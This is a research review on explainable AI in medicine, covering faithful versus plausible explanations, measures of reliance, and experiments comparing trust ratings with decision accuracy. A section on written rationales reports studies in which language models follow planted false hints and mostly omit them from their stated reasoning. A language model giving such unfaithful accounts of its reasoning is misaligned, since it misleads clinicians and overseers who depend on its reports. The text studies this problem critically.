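Variation between explanations is not always a defect, although *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists this kind of instability as one. If a patient has ten signs that point to a disease, two explanations that list different sets of five may both be accurate. Two heartbeats that look alike to a cardiologist may also fall on opposite sides of a threshold in the classifier, in which case their explanations should differ. Someone has to rerun the model on altered inputs to find out whether the model or only the explanation is unstable.

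### Plausible and faithful explanations

A system could also pass all four checks by producing the same false explanation of its outputs every time. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to the reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the output. An expert can report plausibility directly, since it concerns her own reaction, but not faithfulness, which concerns the model.

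Suppose a system labels a heartbeat as a premature ventricular contraction, and its report cites a QRS complex of 162 milliseconds and an inverted T-wave. If many of the premature beats in its training data came from one hospital monitor with a faint electrical hum, the system may have learned to respond to the hum instead of the heartbeat. The label can be right or wrong, and the explanation can be faithful or not, which gives four cases.

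In this case, the label is right and the explanation is faithful. The patient had a premature ventricular contraction, and the system relied on the QRS complex and the T-wave. The cardiologist is right to find the report convincing.

An explanation can be unfaithful even when the label is right. In this case, the patient had a premature ventricular contraction, with a wide QRS complex and an inverted T-wave, but the system responded to hum from the monitor. Every medical statement in the system's report is true, and this patient comes to no harm. However, the next patient may have the same kind of beat on a monitor without hum, and the system may call it normal.

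*Wrong label, faithful explanation.* The beat was normal, but the software mismeasured a noisy trace and the system relied on the false measurements. The report correctly gives these measurements as the system's reason for the label, although they are wrong for the patient. A cardiologist who looks at the trace sees a narrow QRS complex and rejects the label, so the explanation has helped her find the mistake.

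*Wrong label, unfaithful explanation.* The patient has bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens every beat and often inverts the T-wave. The system labelled one of the patient's usual beats as premature because it responded to the hum, not to the two findings in its report, though both are present. A cardiologist could catch the error by noticing that the neighbouring beats are just as wide, but nothing in the report would prompt her to compare them.

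A cardiologist who reads only the report sees the same paragraph in all four cases. If she rates it as plausible, her rating doesn't show which case applies.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, warns of the white box paradox, in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. It also warns that a poor explanation may lead people to reject correct advice. The white box paradox is more dangerous if people prefer explanations that match their own reasoning.

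### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Both failures appeared in an experiment on identifying birds. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) recruited 136 people, most of them with some knowledge of birds, and used a test to class 83 of them as experts. Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The suggestion was right for six birds and wrong for the other six, and in each group three explanations were correct and three were incorrect. Some participants got a written description of features such as a yellow belly and a grey head, while others got the three photographs that the system treated as most similar.

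In this experiment, an explanation counted as "correct" if it fitted the species the AI had named, so the label measured agreement with the output, not faithfulness. For one bird, the AI correctly suggested a Nashville warbler but presented photographs of three other species as the closest matches. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect, although it may have shown fairly accurately how the system compares images.

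Some participants first gave a wrong answer and then received correct advice. Among the non-experts in this group who saw photographs, the share who switched to the correct answer was 26 percentage points higher when the photographs matched the suggested species. For experts the difference was 16 points, with weaker statistical support (p = .10). Bad explanations can therefore lead people to reject correct advice. Errors in the written descriptions made a difference of only 3 points among non-experts, perhaps because a wrong wing colour in a sentence is harder to notice than a photograph of the wrong bird.

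The result for wrong advice is more troubling. Experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the photographs did not fit the AI's wrong suggestion, but only 29% of the time when they did. Matching photographs made the wrong suggestion more convincing. A panel asked to rate those photographs for consistency would presumably have given them high marks. (Half of the AI's suggestions were wrong by design, far more than a usable medical tool would produce, so the percentages themselves do not carry over to clinics.)

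### Written rationales from language models

The hum is an invented example, but researchers have tested whether the reasons language models give for their own answers are the ones that produced those answers. This is a harder case than CLARITY-AI 2.0, where the language model only describes another program's calculations. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes that asking a model for its reasons cannot guarantee that those reasons produced the answer.

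*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports two main tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. In the first, the models had to quote the passage of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on their six models, most of them smaller, and found that removing a cited clinical factor changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

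These percentages are an imperfect measure of how often models used the deleted clues. One exam question describes a baby with recurrent infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, all of which point to the same rare syndrome. A model that used all four clues might well keep its answer after losing any one of them. Redundancy could also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But a question with several strong clues is easier to answer, and deleting one clue is less likely to change the answer, so we would expect the same pattern even if the explanations were faithful. The percentages could also overstate the effect of deletions, because models sometimes change their answers between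 identical runs.

The second test gives clearer evidence. Afolabi and colleagues added a false hint to each question, such as a line saying the correct answer was B. The models chose the hinted wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. When a hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation omits a known cause of the answer. Hints this blunt are rare in medicine, but a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have a similar effect.

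Models that reason at length before answering seem to give more faithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies, such as a model justifying the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, and found that these models were generally more faithful but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests with similar results, along with evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. A faithfulness rate measured on one model and one set of exam questions is therefore weak evidence about another model in a clinic, and newer models need to be tested separately.

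A complete and medically correct rationale gives an expert rating transparency only weak evidence about how the model reached its answer, and the evidence is weaker still if training rewarded the model for explanations that people like. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, argues that faithfulness needs its own score because a model's response can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. The review found no clinical study that traced the causes of an answer inside a model, so the evidence in medicine so far comes from changing inputs and observing outputs.

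Even researchers who study faithfulness can confuse it with the quality of an answer. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians rate the models' answers to patients' questions, and describe these ratings as measures of faithfulness. But the physicians scored logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, all of which they could judge without knowing anything about what produced the answer.

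### When an expert's check is enough

One defence of expert ratings is that doctors mostly need to know whether the advice is right, and that experts are good at spotting medically false reasons. Two studies provide evidence for this. In *ECG-R1* (2026), four licensed cardiologists scored heart-trace interpretations from two AI models for factual errors, and the models averaged 4.34 and 3.89. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the five physicians also distinguished clearly between the three language models, whereas ten laypeople rated them all about equally well.

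Checking an explanation's stated findings against the case gives experts real information about the output. If a report cites a wide QRS complex and the trace shows a narrow one, something has gone wrong, whether or not the report is faithful to the model's reasoning. If the stated findings are true and together establish the diagnosis, then the diagnosis is right however the model arrived at it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations of AI advice help people decide to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation.

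An expert's check is therefore enough for a decision about one patient if she can compare the stated findings with the patient's data and the findings settle the question. The patient with bundle branch block does have a wide QRS complex and an inverted T-wave, but these findings do not settle whether the beat is a premature ventricular contraction. A report that also stated whether the beat came early and whether the neighbouring beats were narrow would give the cardiologist much more to verify.

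Forecasts often fail the second condition too. If a model predicts that an intensive care patient will deteriorate overnight and lists age and falling blood pressure as reasons, a nurse can confirm both facts but not the forecast. She can reject reasons that are false or irrelevant, but even when they are true and relevant, she still has to rely partly on the model.

Checking individual cases is also not enough to show how the system will perform elsewhere. A system that responds to the hum can produce the right label and true medical findings for patient after patient at the hospital with the noisy monitor, so cardiologists there could verify every report without finding the problem. To find it, someone would have to rerun the model with the hum removed from the recordings, or test it on recordings from another hospital.

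## Reliance and decision quality

To compare ratings with decisions, researchers need measures of what people do with an AI's advice and of how good their final decisions are.

Reliance is the behaviour of following advice. It often accompanies trust, but either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

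Researchers can measure reliance by asking people about it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a questionnaire that sorts reported behaviour into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. But thoughtless users may be the least likely to recognise their behaviour as thoughtless, so recording users' decisions is safer than relying on their reports.

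### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a cardiologist classifies 100 heartbeats as normal or abnormal, sees an AI system's answer for each, and can then change her own. Before she changes any answers, the results are as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist right | 56 | 14 |
| Cardiologist wrong | 24 | 6 |

On her own, the expert gets 70 of 100 cases right, and the AI gets 80 right. Each case has only two possible answers, so they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 62 cases. If she keeps her answers in those cases, only the other 38 can change. She should switch to the AI's answer in the 24 cases where it is right and keep her own in the 14 where she is right.

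The hospital tests two explanations of the same AI answers. With explanation A, she corrects 20 of her 24 mistakes but keeps only 5 of her 14 right answers that the AI contradicts. With explanation B, she corrects 16 of the mistakes and keeps 11 of the right answers.

| Measure | Definition | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 91/100 = 91% | 81/100 = 81% |
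| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 29/38 = 76% | 19/38 = 50% |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers, out of all answers | 81/100 = 81% | 83/100 = 83% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers, out of all initial disagreements | 25/38 = 66% | 27/38 = 71% |
| Over-reliance | Switches to wrong advice, out of disagreements where the AI is wrong | 9/14 = 64% | 3/14 = 21% |
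| Under-reliance | Refusals of right advice, out of disagreements where the AI is right | 4/24 = 17% | 8/24 = 33% |
| Relative AI reliance | Initially wrong answers corrected after right advice | 20/24 = 83% | 16/24 = 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | Initially right answers kept after wrong advice | 5/14 = 36% | 11/14 = 79% |

The cardiologist follows the AI more often with A than with B. People who follow a system more often may also report more trust in it, so A could easily earn the higher trust score. But she makes 19 mistakes with A and 17 with B, because with B she corrects four fewer of her initial mistakes but keeps six more of her initially correct answers.

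The agreement rate is the least informative of these measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI independently gave the same answer, because the person may have kept her own judgment. In the example, the agreement rate would be 62% even if the cardiologist never looked at the AI's answers. The switch rate avoids this problem by excluding cases of initial agreement, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

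He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used both of these rates alongside accuracy and the two relative measures in the last rows of the table, which come from Schemmer and colleagues. As formulas, these are

relative AI reliance = corrected answers / (corrected answers + refusals of right advice)

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers given up).

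Schemmer and colleagues report the two ratios as a pair because a cardiologist can easily get a perfect score on either one alone. If she always switches to the AI's advice, her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is zero. If she never switches, the scores are reversed. She has to tell right advice from wrong to score well on both.

In a yes–no task, the two ratios are 100% minus over-reliance and 100% minus under-reliance, so 36% self-reliance with A means 64% over-reliance. With more than two options, this may not hold. The table's definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance follow *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), whose participants included doctors choosing among four diagnoses. If a doctor switched from one wrong diagnosis to another that the AI suggested, that would count as over-reliance but wouldn't affect relative self-reliance, which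 covers only answers that were right at first.

### Doing better than either alone

Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for appropriate reliance. The person with the AI must be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

To beat the AI, the cardiologist has to keep more right answers against wrong advice than she refuses pieces of right advice. If IA is the number of cases where only she is right at first, and CA the number where only the AI is right, the condition is

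relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA.

With A, this is 5 > 4, and with B it is 11 > 8, so she gets one more case right than the AI with A and three more with B. To beat her own unaided accuracy, she has to change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and she does so with both explanations (20 against 9 with A, and 16 against 3 with B). Both therefore meet the standard, though A only just, because a hospital that let the AI decide every case would get only one fewer right in 100.

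Which explanation is better also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI had been right in 33 of the 38 disagreements instead of 24, and the cardiologist's two ratios had stayed the same for each explanation, she would have got about 29 of the 38 right with A and 26 with B. Following advice uncritically causes few errors when the advice is nearly always right, so an explanation that encourages it can lead to more correct decisions. A comparison of two explanations may not hold for a better model, or for users who are better or worse at the task.

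### How often people follow advice and how well they choose

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out how much can be inferred about accuracy in yes–no tasks from how often a person follows an AI. If an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10, a person could follow it in those seven and override it in the other three, getting all ten right. She could also follow it in seven cases by accepting all three wrong answers and overriding three right ones, which would leave her with four right. Following this AI 70% of the time is therefore compatible with accuracy from 40% to 100%.

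A person who followed an AI at random 70% of the time, when the AI was right 70% of the time, would be right in an expected 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The first product is the right advice she accepts, and the second is the wrong advice she rejects. The cardiologist's AI is right 80% of the time, so following it at random as often as she did would give 75% accuracy with A (91% of cases) and 69% with B (81% of cases). She reached 81% with A and 83% with B, which is 6 points better than random with A and 14 points better with B. The explanations therefore differ by 8 points on this measure, compared with 2 points in final accuracy.

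It may be unfair to call every acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance, because some errors are impossible to detect from the information a person has. Schemmer and colleagues note that if all of an AI's errors were undetectable, the most accurate policy would be to follow it always if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. A cardiologist who sensibly followed an undetectably wrong answer would still count as over-reliant, because the measure is based only on the outcome.

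In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation and treat it separately from the ability to tell cases apart. They compare people's performance with the payoff that a perfectly rational person would expect in the same task with the same information. Researchers can then estimate how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by failing to distinguish the cases. This method is fairer to the decision-maker than counting how often they accept wrong advice, but it takes more work because researchers have to specify what information was available and what each outcome is worth.

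Final accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but missing an abnormal beat may be much worse than flagging a normal one. Suppose that 5 of the 19 mistakes with A are missed abnormal beats, compared with 10 of the 17 with B, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 5. The total harm is then 5 × 5 + 14 = 39 units with A and 10 × 5 + 7 = 57 with B, so A leads to better decisions despite its lower accuracy. Decision quality usually means accuracy in this literature, but in medicine the two kinds of error are worth reporting separately.

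### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on which of these quantities to report or what to call them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three views. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, in which people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. The other two took the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

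*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lines up the names that the three views give to the same decisions:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
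| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

When a cardiologist corrects her mistake after receiving correct advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" in one paper and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Readers who compare over-reliance figures across papers without checking the definitions could easily mistake an improvement for a harm.

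The traditional view also doesn't show whether the advice changed anything. In a yes–no task, the final answer is right exactly when the cardiologist accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so the share of decisions that count as appropriate reliance is identical to final accuracy, 81% with A and 83% with B. In 56 of the 100 cases, she gets credit for appropriate reliance although she had already found the right answer.

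Over-reliance can be calculated in different ways. With explanation A, the cardiologist abandons nine right answers because of wrong advice. Srinivasan and Thomason would divide nine by the 14 disagreements where the AI was wrong, which gives 64%. Under the traditional view, she also over-relies in the six cases where she and the AI made the same mistake, which gives 15 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides nine by all 38 initial disagreements, which gives 24%. A meta-analysis that averaged these three numbers would be averaging different quantities.

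The most common measure in the 22 studies was final accuracy, which 16 reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight used the agreement rate and eight used the switch rate. In 20 of the studies, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision. Only this design lets researchers observe directly who would have been right without the advice, though making people commit first may change how they use it.

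Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept only studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, so their counts cover the field's more careful studies. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. The studies averaged 309 participants. By contrast, the medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed used small panels of real clinicians and often did not record behaviour. Most evidence on measured reliance therefore comes from people with little training in the task, while the ratings in studies like CLARITY-AI come from specialists.

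### Systems, people and cases

The claim that ratings track decision quality can mean three different things:

- People make better decisions with the systems or explanations that they rate higher.
- People who report more trust make better decisions than people who report less.
- A person reports more trust on the cases where the AI is right than on the cases where it is wrong.

Each can be true while the others are false. Suppose four doctors use two systems and rate their trust from 1 to 7.

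| Doctor | System | Trust | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | X | 7 | 86% |
| Dr Brown | X | 5 | 90% |
| Dr Clark | Y | 5 | 71% |
| Dr Davis | Y | 3 | 79% |

System X gets an average trust rating of 6 and Y gets 4, and the doctors who use X are right 88% of the time, compared with 75% for Y. But of the two doctors who use each system, the more trusting one is less accurate. A researcher who pooled all four doctors would find a correlation of .34 between trust and accuracy and might conclude that more trusting doctors make better decisions, even though the correlation comes entirely from the difference between the systems.

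The table also cannot show whether any doctor's trust follows the AI's performance from case to case. If a system is right 75% of the time, a doctor who rates every case 5 has the same average as a doctor who gives a 6 whenever the AI is right and a 2 whenever it is wrong (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5). Only the second doctor's ratings distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, but the two doctors would probably have similar scores on a single questionnaire at the end of a study.

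The evidence that trust responds to quality is fairly good when the systems being compared differ a lot. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed experiments that varied the reliability of an automated aid and found that trust and reliance consistently rose with it. In a later published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance, so a system can gain a lot of trust without a matching change in what people do. Explanations are a harder test than reliability because two explanations can earn different ratings when the underlying advice is the same, as with A and B.

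People's trust in a system is weakly related to how much they rely on it. The correlations in Patton's review averaged .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. One reason is that people also follow a system because the task is hard or they are overloaded, whether they trust it or not.

Even if people who trusted an AI more did follow its advice much more, they would not necessarily make better decisions. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with higher trust corrected more of their own mistakes (higher relative AI reliance) but also gave up more of their right answers (lower relative self-reliance). Srinivasan and Thomason saw a similar trade-off among doctors, who accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it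 was higher.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Always following an AI that is right 80% of the time would make the cardiologist who is right 70% of the time alone more accurate, but it would make a colleague who is right 90% of the time less accurate. The correlation between trust and accuracy could therefore be positive among novices and negative among experts who use the same system, so results from online volunteers may not hold for specialists.

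The question about individual cases comes closest to appropriate reliance, since it concerns whether people know when to follow the AI. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had 208 online participants decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. They also rated how useful the explanation was to their decision from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.30 when the AI was right and 4.56 when it was wrong, and participants used 73% of the right verdicts but only 36% of the wrong ones. The ratings measured usefulness rather than trust, but they tracked correctness to some extent. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and most opened both for every claim, which probably helped them notice errors.

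In the same experiment, participants who saw reasons for the verdict gave an average usefulness rating of 5.12, compared with 4.70 for those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty restated. Yet Warren and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Usefulness ratings therefore helped identify which verdicts to use, but not which kind of explanation would change people's use of them.

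Different users of this research need different comparisons. A hospital choosing between two products needs to compare the accuracy of final decisions made with each, to see whether the better-rated product leads to better decisions. A cardiologist deciding whether to go by her own feeling of trust needs to know whether that feeling is stronger on cases where the AI is right. *Beyond AI Literacy* similarly argues that trust scores cannot establish good judgment unless trust also changes with evidence about the system's performance.

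### Why a weak correlation can understate a link

Some of the weakness in these correlations comes from noisy measurement. A trust score depends partly on mood, attention and the reading of particular words, and a score for decisions depends partly on which cases a person happened to get. If the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

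If the true correlation between trust and relative self-reliance is .5, and the reliability is .7 for the trust scale and .5 for the measure of relative self-reliance, the observed correlation will be about .5 × √(.7 × .5) = .30. A reader who squared this number would think that trust explained 9% of the differences between people in relative self-reliance, when the true figure is 25%.

Behavioural measures are often noisier than trust ratings. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the trust scale had a high alpha of .89. But each participant judged only 16 hotel reviews, and the AI was correct on eight of them. Participants were correct about 55% of the time on their own, so a typical participant would have been wrong at first on about four of those eight. That participant's score for relative AI reliance is then based on four decisions. If she truly follows correct advice half the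 time in such cases, her score still has a 62.5% chance of being off by at least 25 percentage points.

Testing each person on more cases makes the measure of decision quality much more reliable. If any two such decisions by the same person correlate at .1, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a reliability of .31 for four decisions and .82 for 40. With a trust scale as reliable as the one in that experiment, a true correlation of .5 between trust and decision quality would appear as .26 with four decisions per person and .43 with 40. Doctors have little time for experiments, so studies with experts may be especially prone to underestimating the correlation.

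Small samples can also make correlations come out much too high or too low. Patton's review includes a study with six participants that found correlations of −.16 and .71 between trust and use of automation. The 95% confidence interval for the higher one runs from about −.24 to .97, so it is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. Recruiting more people narrows the interval, but unreliable measures still weaken the correlation, as much in a study of 1,000 people as in a study of 20.

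Noise does not fully explain low correlations, however. If the studies in Patton's review had reliabilities of .7 and .5, the average correlation of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of .15 / .59 = .25, which is still weak. Measurement errors can also inflate a correlation if they affect both measures in the same way. For example, a participant in a cheerful mood might give high ratings both for trust and for how often she expects to follow the AI. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how often she actually follows it.

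Correlations also shrink when everybody gives nearly the same rating. If 11 of 12 cardiologists agree that a report increases their trust, any correlation between their answers and the quality of their decisions would depend almost entirely on how the one dissenter performed, even if decision quality were measured perfectly.

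## Experiments that compare ratings with decisions

To test whether ratings and decisions correlate, researchers have to collect both from the same people on the same task. An early and widely known experiment asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, a question most adults can answer without training.

### Judging the fat content of meals

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had 102 US adults, recruited online, judge 24 photographs of meals. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw an AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the meals.

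The 65 people in the last group saw two kinds of explanation, each for 12 of the 24 meals. One kind showed photographs of four meals that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised as the main nutrients, which works more like a rule that a meal with fatty ingredients is fatty. After every four meals, participants rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

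| Help from the AI | Trust | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | – | – |
| Answer only | 3.17 | 68% | – | – |
| Answer and similar meals | 3.44 | 74% | 78% | 63% |
| Answer and ingredient list | 3.68 | 73% | 81% | 48% |

(The overall figures in the last two rows are calculated from the columns to their right, for an AI that is right three times in four.)

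The experiment became well known for the result in the last column. Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. One reason may be that photographs of "similar" meals make some mistakes easy to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and participants could notice the error by comparing the plate with the photographs.

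Summaries of the experiment often leave out the other columns. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two kinds of explanation, because the AI was usually right and people did about equally well with both kinds when it was. If we take the small difference in favour of ingredient lists (81% against 78%) at face value, the two kinds would lead to equal overall accuracy with an AI that is right on 83% of meals. With a more accurate AI, the more trusted explanation would also lead to more correct answers.

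Having an explanation also raised both trust (from 3.17 to 3.56) and accuracy (from 68% to 74%). Someone who saw only the trust ratings would therefore have been right to choose an explanation over none, but the ratings would not have helped them choose which kind. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

The evidence is stronger for the comparison between the two kinds of explanation than for the comparison with no explanation. Everyone in the group of 65 saw both kinds, so Buçinca and colleagues could compare each person's results across the two. The comparison with no explanation is between those 65 people and 19 others, and the statistical test treats their 2,016 answers as independent, although answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If they correlate at only .05, 24 answers from one person carry about as much information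 as 11 independent ones, and the six-point gain in accuracy is no longer statistically significant. The team repeated both of its online experiments with almost the same set-up and reports the same main results, which is reassuring.

The gap between 48% and 63% is also only about half a meal per person, because each participant saw about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation.

All these figures are averages for whole conditions. The paper does not report whether people who trusted the AI more made worse decisions, or whether trust fell on the meals that the AI got wrong. The experiment also compared only two kinds of explanation, and ratings unrelated to decision quality would rank a single pair correctly half the time. It therefore shows that people can catch fewer errors with the explanation they trust more, but not how often this happens. The abstract's statement that subjective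 measures did not predict performance is too broad, because trust and accuracy both rose when people got explanations.

### Predicting the AI's answer

In a second experiment, 183 other people saw the same meals and the same two kinds of explanation, but they had to predict what the AI would answer. They were also told the true fat content, so they didn't need to know anything about food. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the system is supposed to support. Baer and colleagues also used a proxy task when they had people predict labels for wavy curves.

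Participants in the prediction task trusted the AI more with similar meals (3.55) than with ingredient lists (3.40), and 62% said they would prefer similar meals if they had to judge fat content. But 63% of the people who actually judged fat content preferred ingredient lists. Prediction accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, so it did not indicate that one kind would help people catch more errors.

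A design team that relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that actual users liked less, though those users happened to catch more errors with it.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversal has to do with mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, and participants found the ingredient lists slightly more mentally demanding (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). People who judge meals can skip the explanation and accept the answer, and they may also take a list that looks demanding as a sign of competence. This is a conjecture, since the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations, but a small third study fits it. Eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar meals.

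The reversal is a problem for expert panels. The 12 cardiologists in the CLARITY-AI survey only read and rated reports, which is closer to the proxy task than to clinical work. Their ratings may therefore not predict well even the ratings they would give after using the reports in their work.

### Trust and the use of explanations

In their fact-checking experiment, first released in January 2026, Warren and colleagues also compared individual participants, not just conditions. Participants completed a ten-item trust questionnaire after the task. Their trust scores correlated at .26 with how often they based a decision on the AI's explanation and at −.29 with how often they based one on the source documents. Those who trusted the system more apparently relied more on its explanations and less on the sources.

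Both correlations are weak, and trust accounts for 7% to 8% of the differences between people. Participants also reported what each decision was based on, so each correlation is between two self-reports.

The paper also reports a correlation of .425 between trust and the share of AI verdicts that people used, which is a measure of behaviour. This number can't be right if the figures printed next to it are. Within the three groups, which saw different explanations, the same correlation is given as −.35, −.17 and −.35. These could combine into a positive correlation only if the groups with more trust also used the AI far more. But average trust ranged only from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and average use of the verdicts from 52% to 58%. A simple sign error in the group figures wouldn't explain the discrepancy either, because the combined correlation would then be at most about .36.

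Even if the figure of .425 is correct, it does not show that trust is correlated with good decisions, because the AI was wrong on half of the claims. On average, participants used a right verdict or declined a wrong one in 69% of their decisions. Warren and colleagues do not report the correlation between this percentage and trust, which would have been very informative.

In the published version of the study, the researchers reinterpreted the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of them, reprints this version. The items and the correlations are the same, including the ones that contradict each other.

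The new name fits four of the ten items, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". The other six concern beliefs about the system's competence and honesty and its developers' good intentions, rather than reliance.

The choice of name affects what the study contributes. If the questionnaire measures trust, a correlation with use of the AI links an attitude to behaviour. If it measures subjective reliance, the correlation may show little more than that people who have just relied on a system say they would rely on it. This second interpretation is hard to rule out because participants answered after the task. A reviewer collecting studies of trust could easily include the January version and exclude the published one, although the data are identical.

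In Sun, participants used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using the source documents, and in 64% of the others. This fits the idea that reading the documents makes people less willing to accept the AI's verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdicts they rejected were wrong.

### Confidence without accuracy

Some studies ask people how confident they are in their own answers instead of how much they trust the system. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this confidence in the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The participants, 27 master's students, solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or a written rationale. They could change their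 answer at each step.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence, so anyone who judged by confidence would have wrongly credited the explanation with the improvement in accuracy.

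The explanations did not help students when the AI was wrong either. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 trials in more detail, and the AI was wrong in 98 of them. Students were right in 33 of these before they saw the explanation and in 33 afterwards. In the 108 trials where the AI was right, the number of correct student answers fell from 70 to 67.

However, the explanation always came last, and no group got a third look at the puzzle without one, so some of the extra confidence may have come from spending more time on it. With only 27 students, the experiment could also easily have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy.

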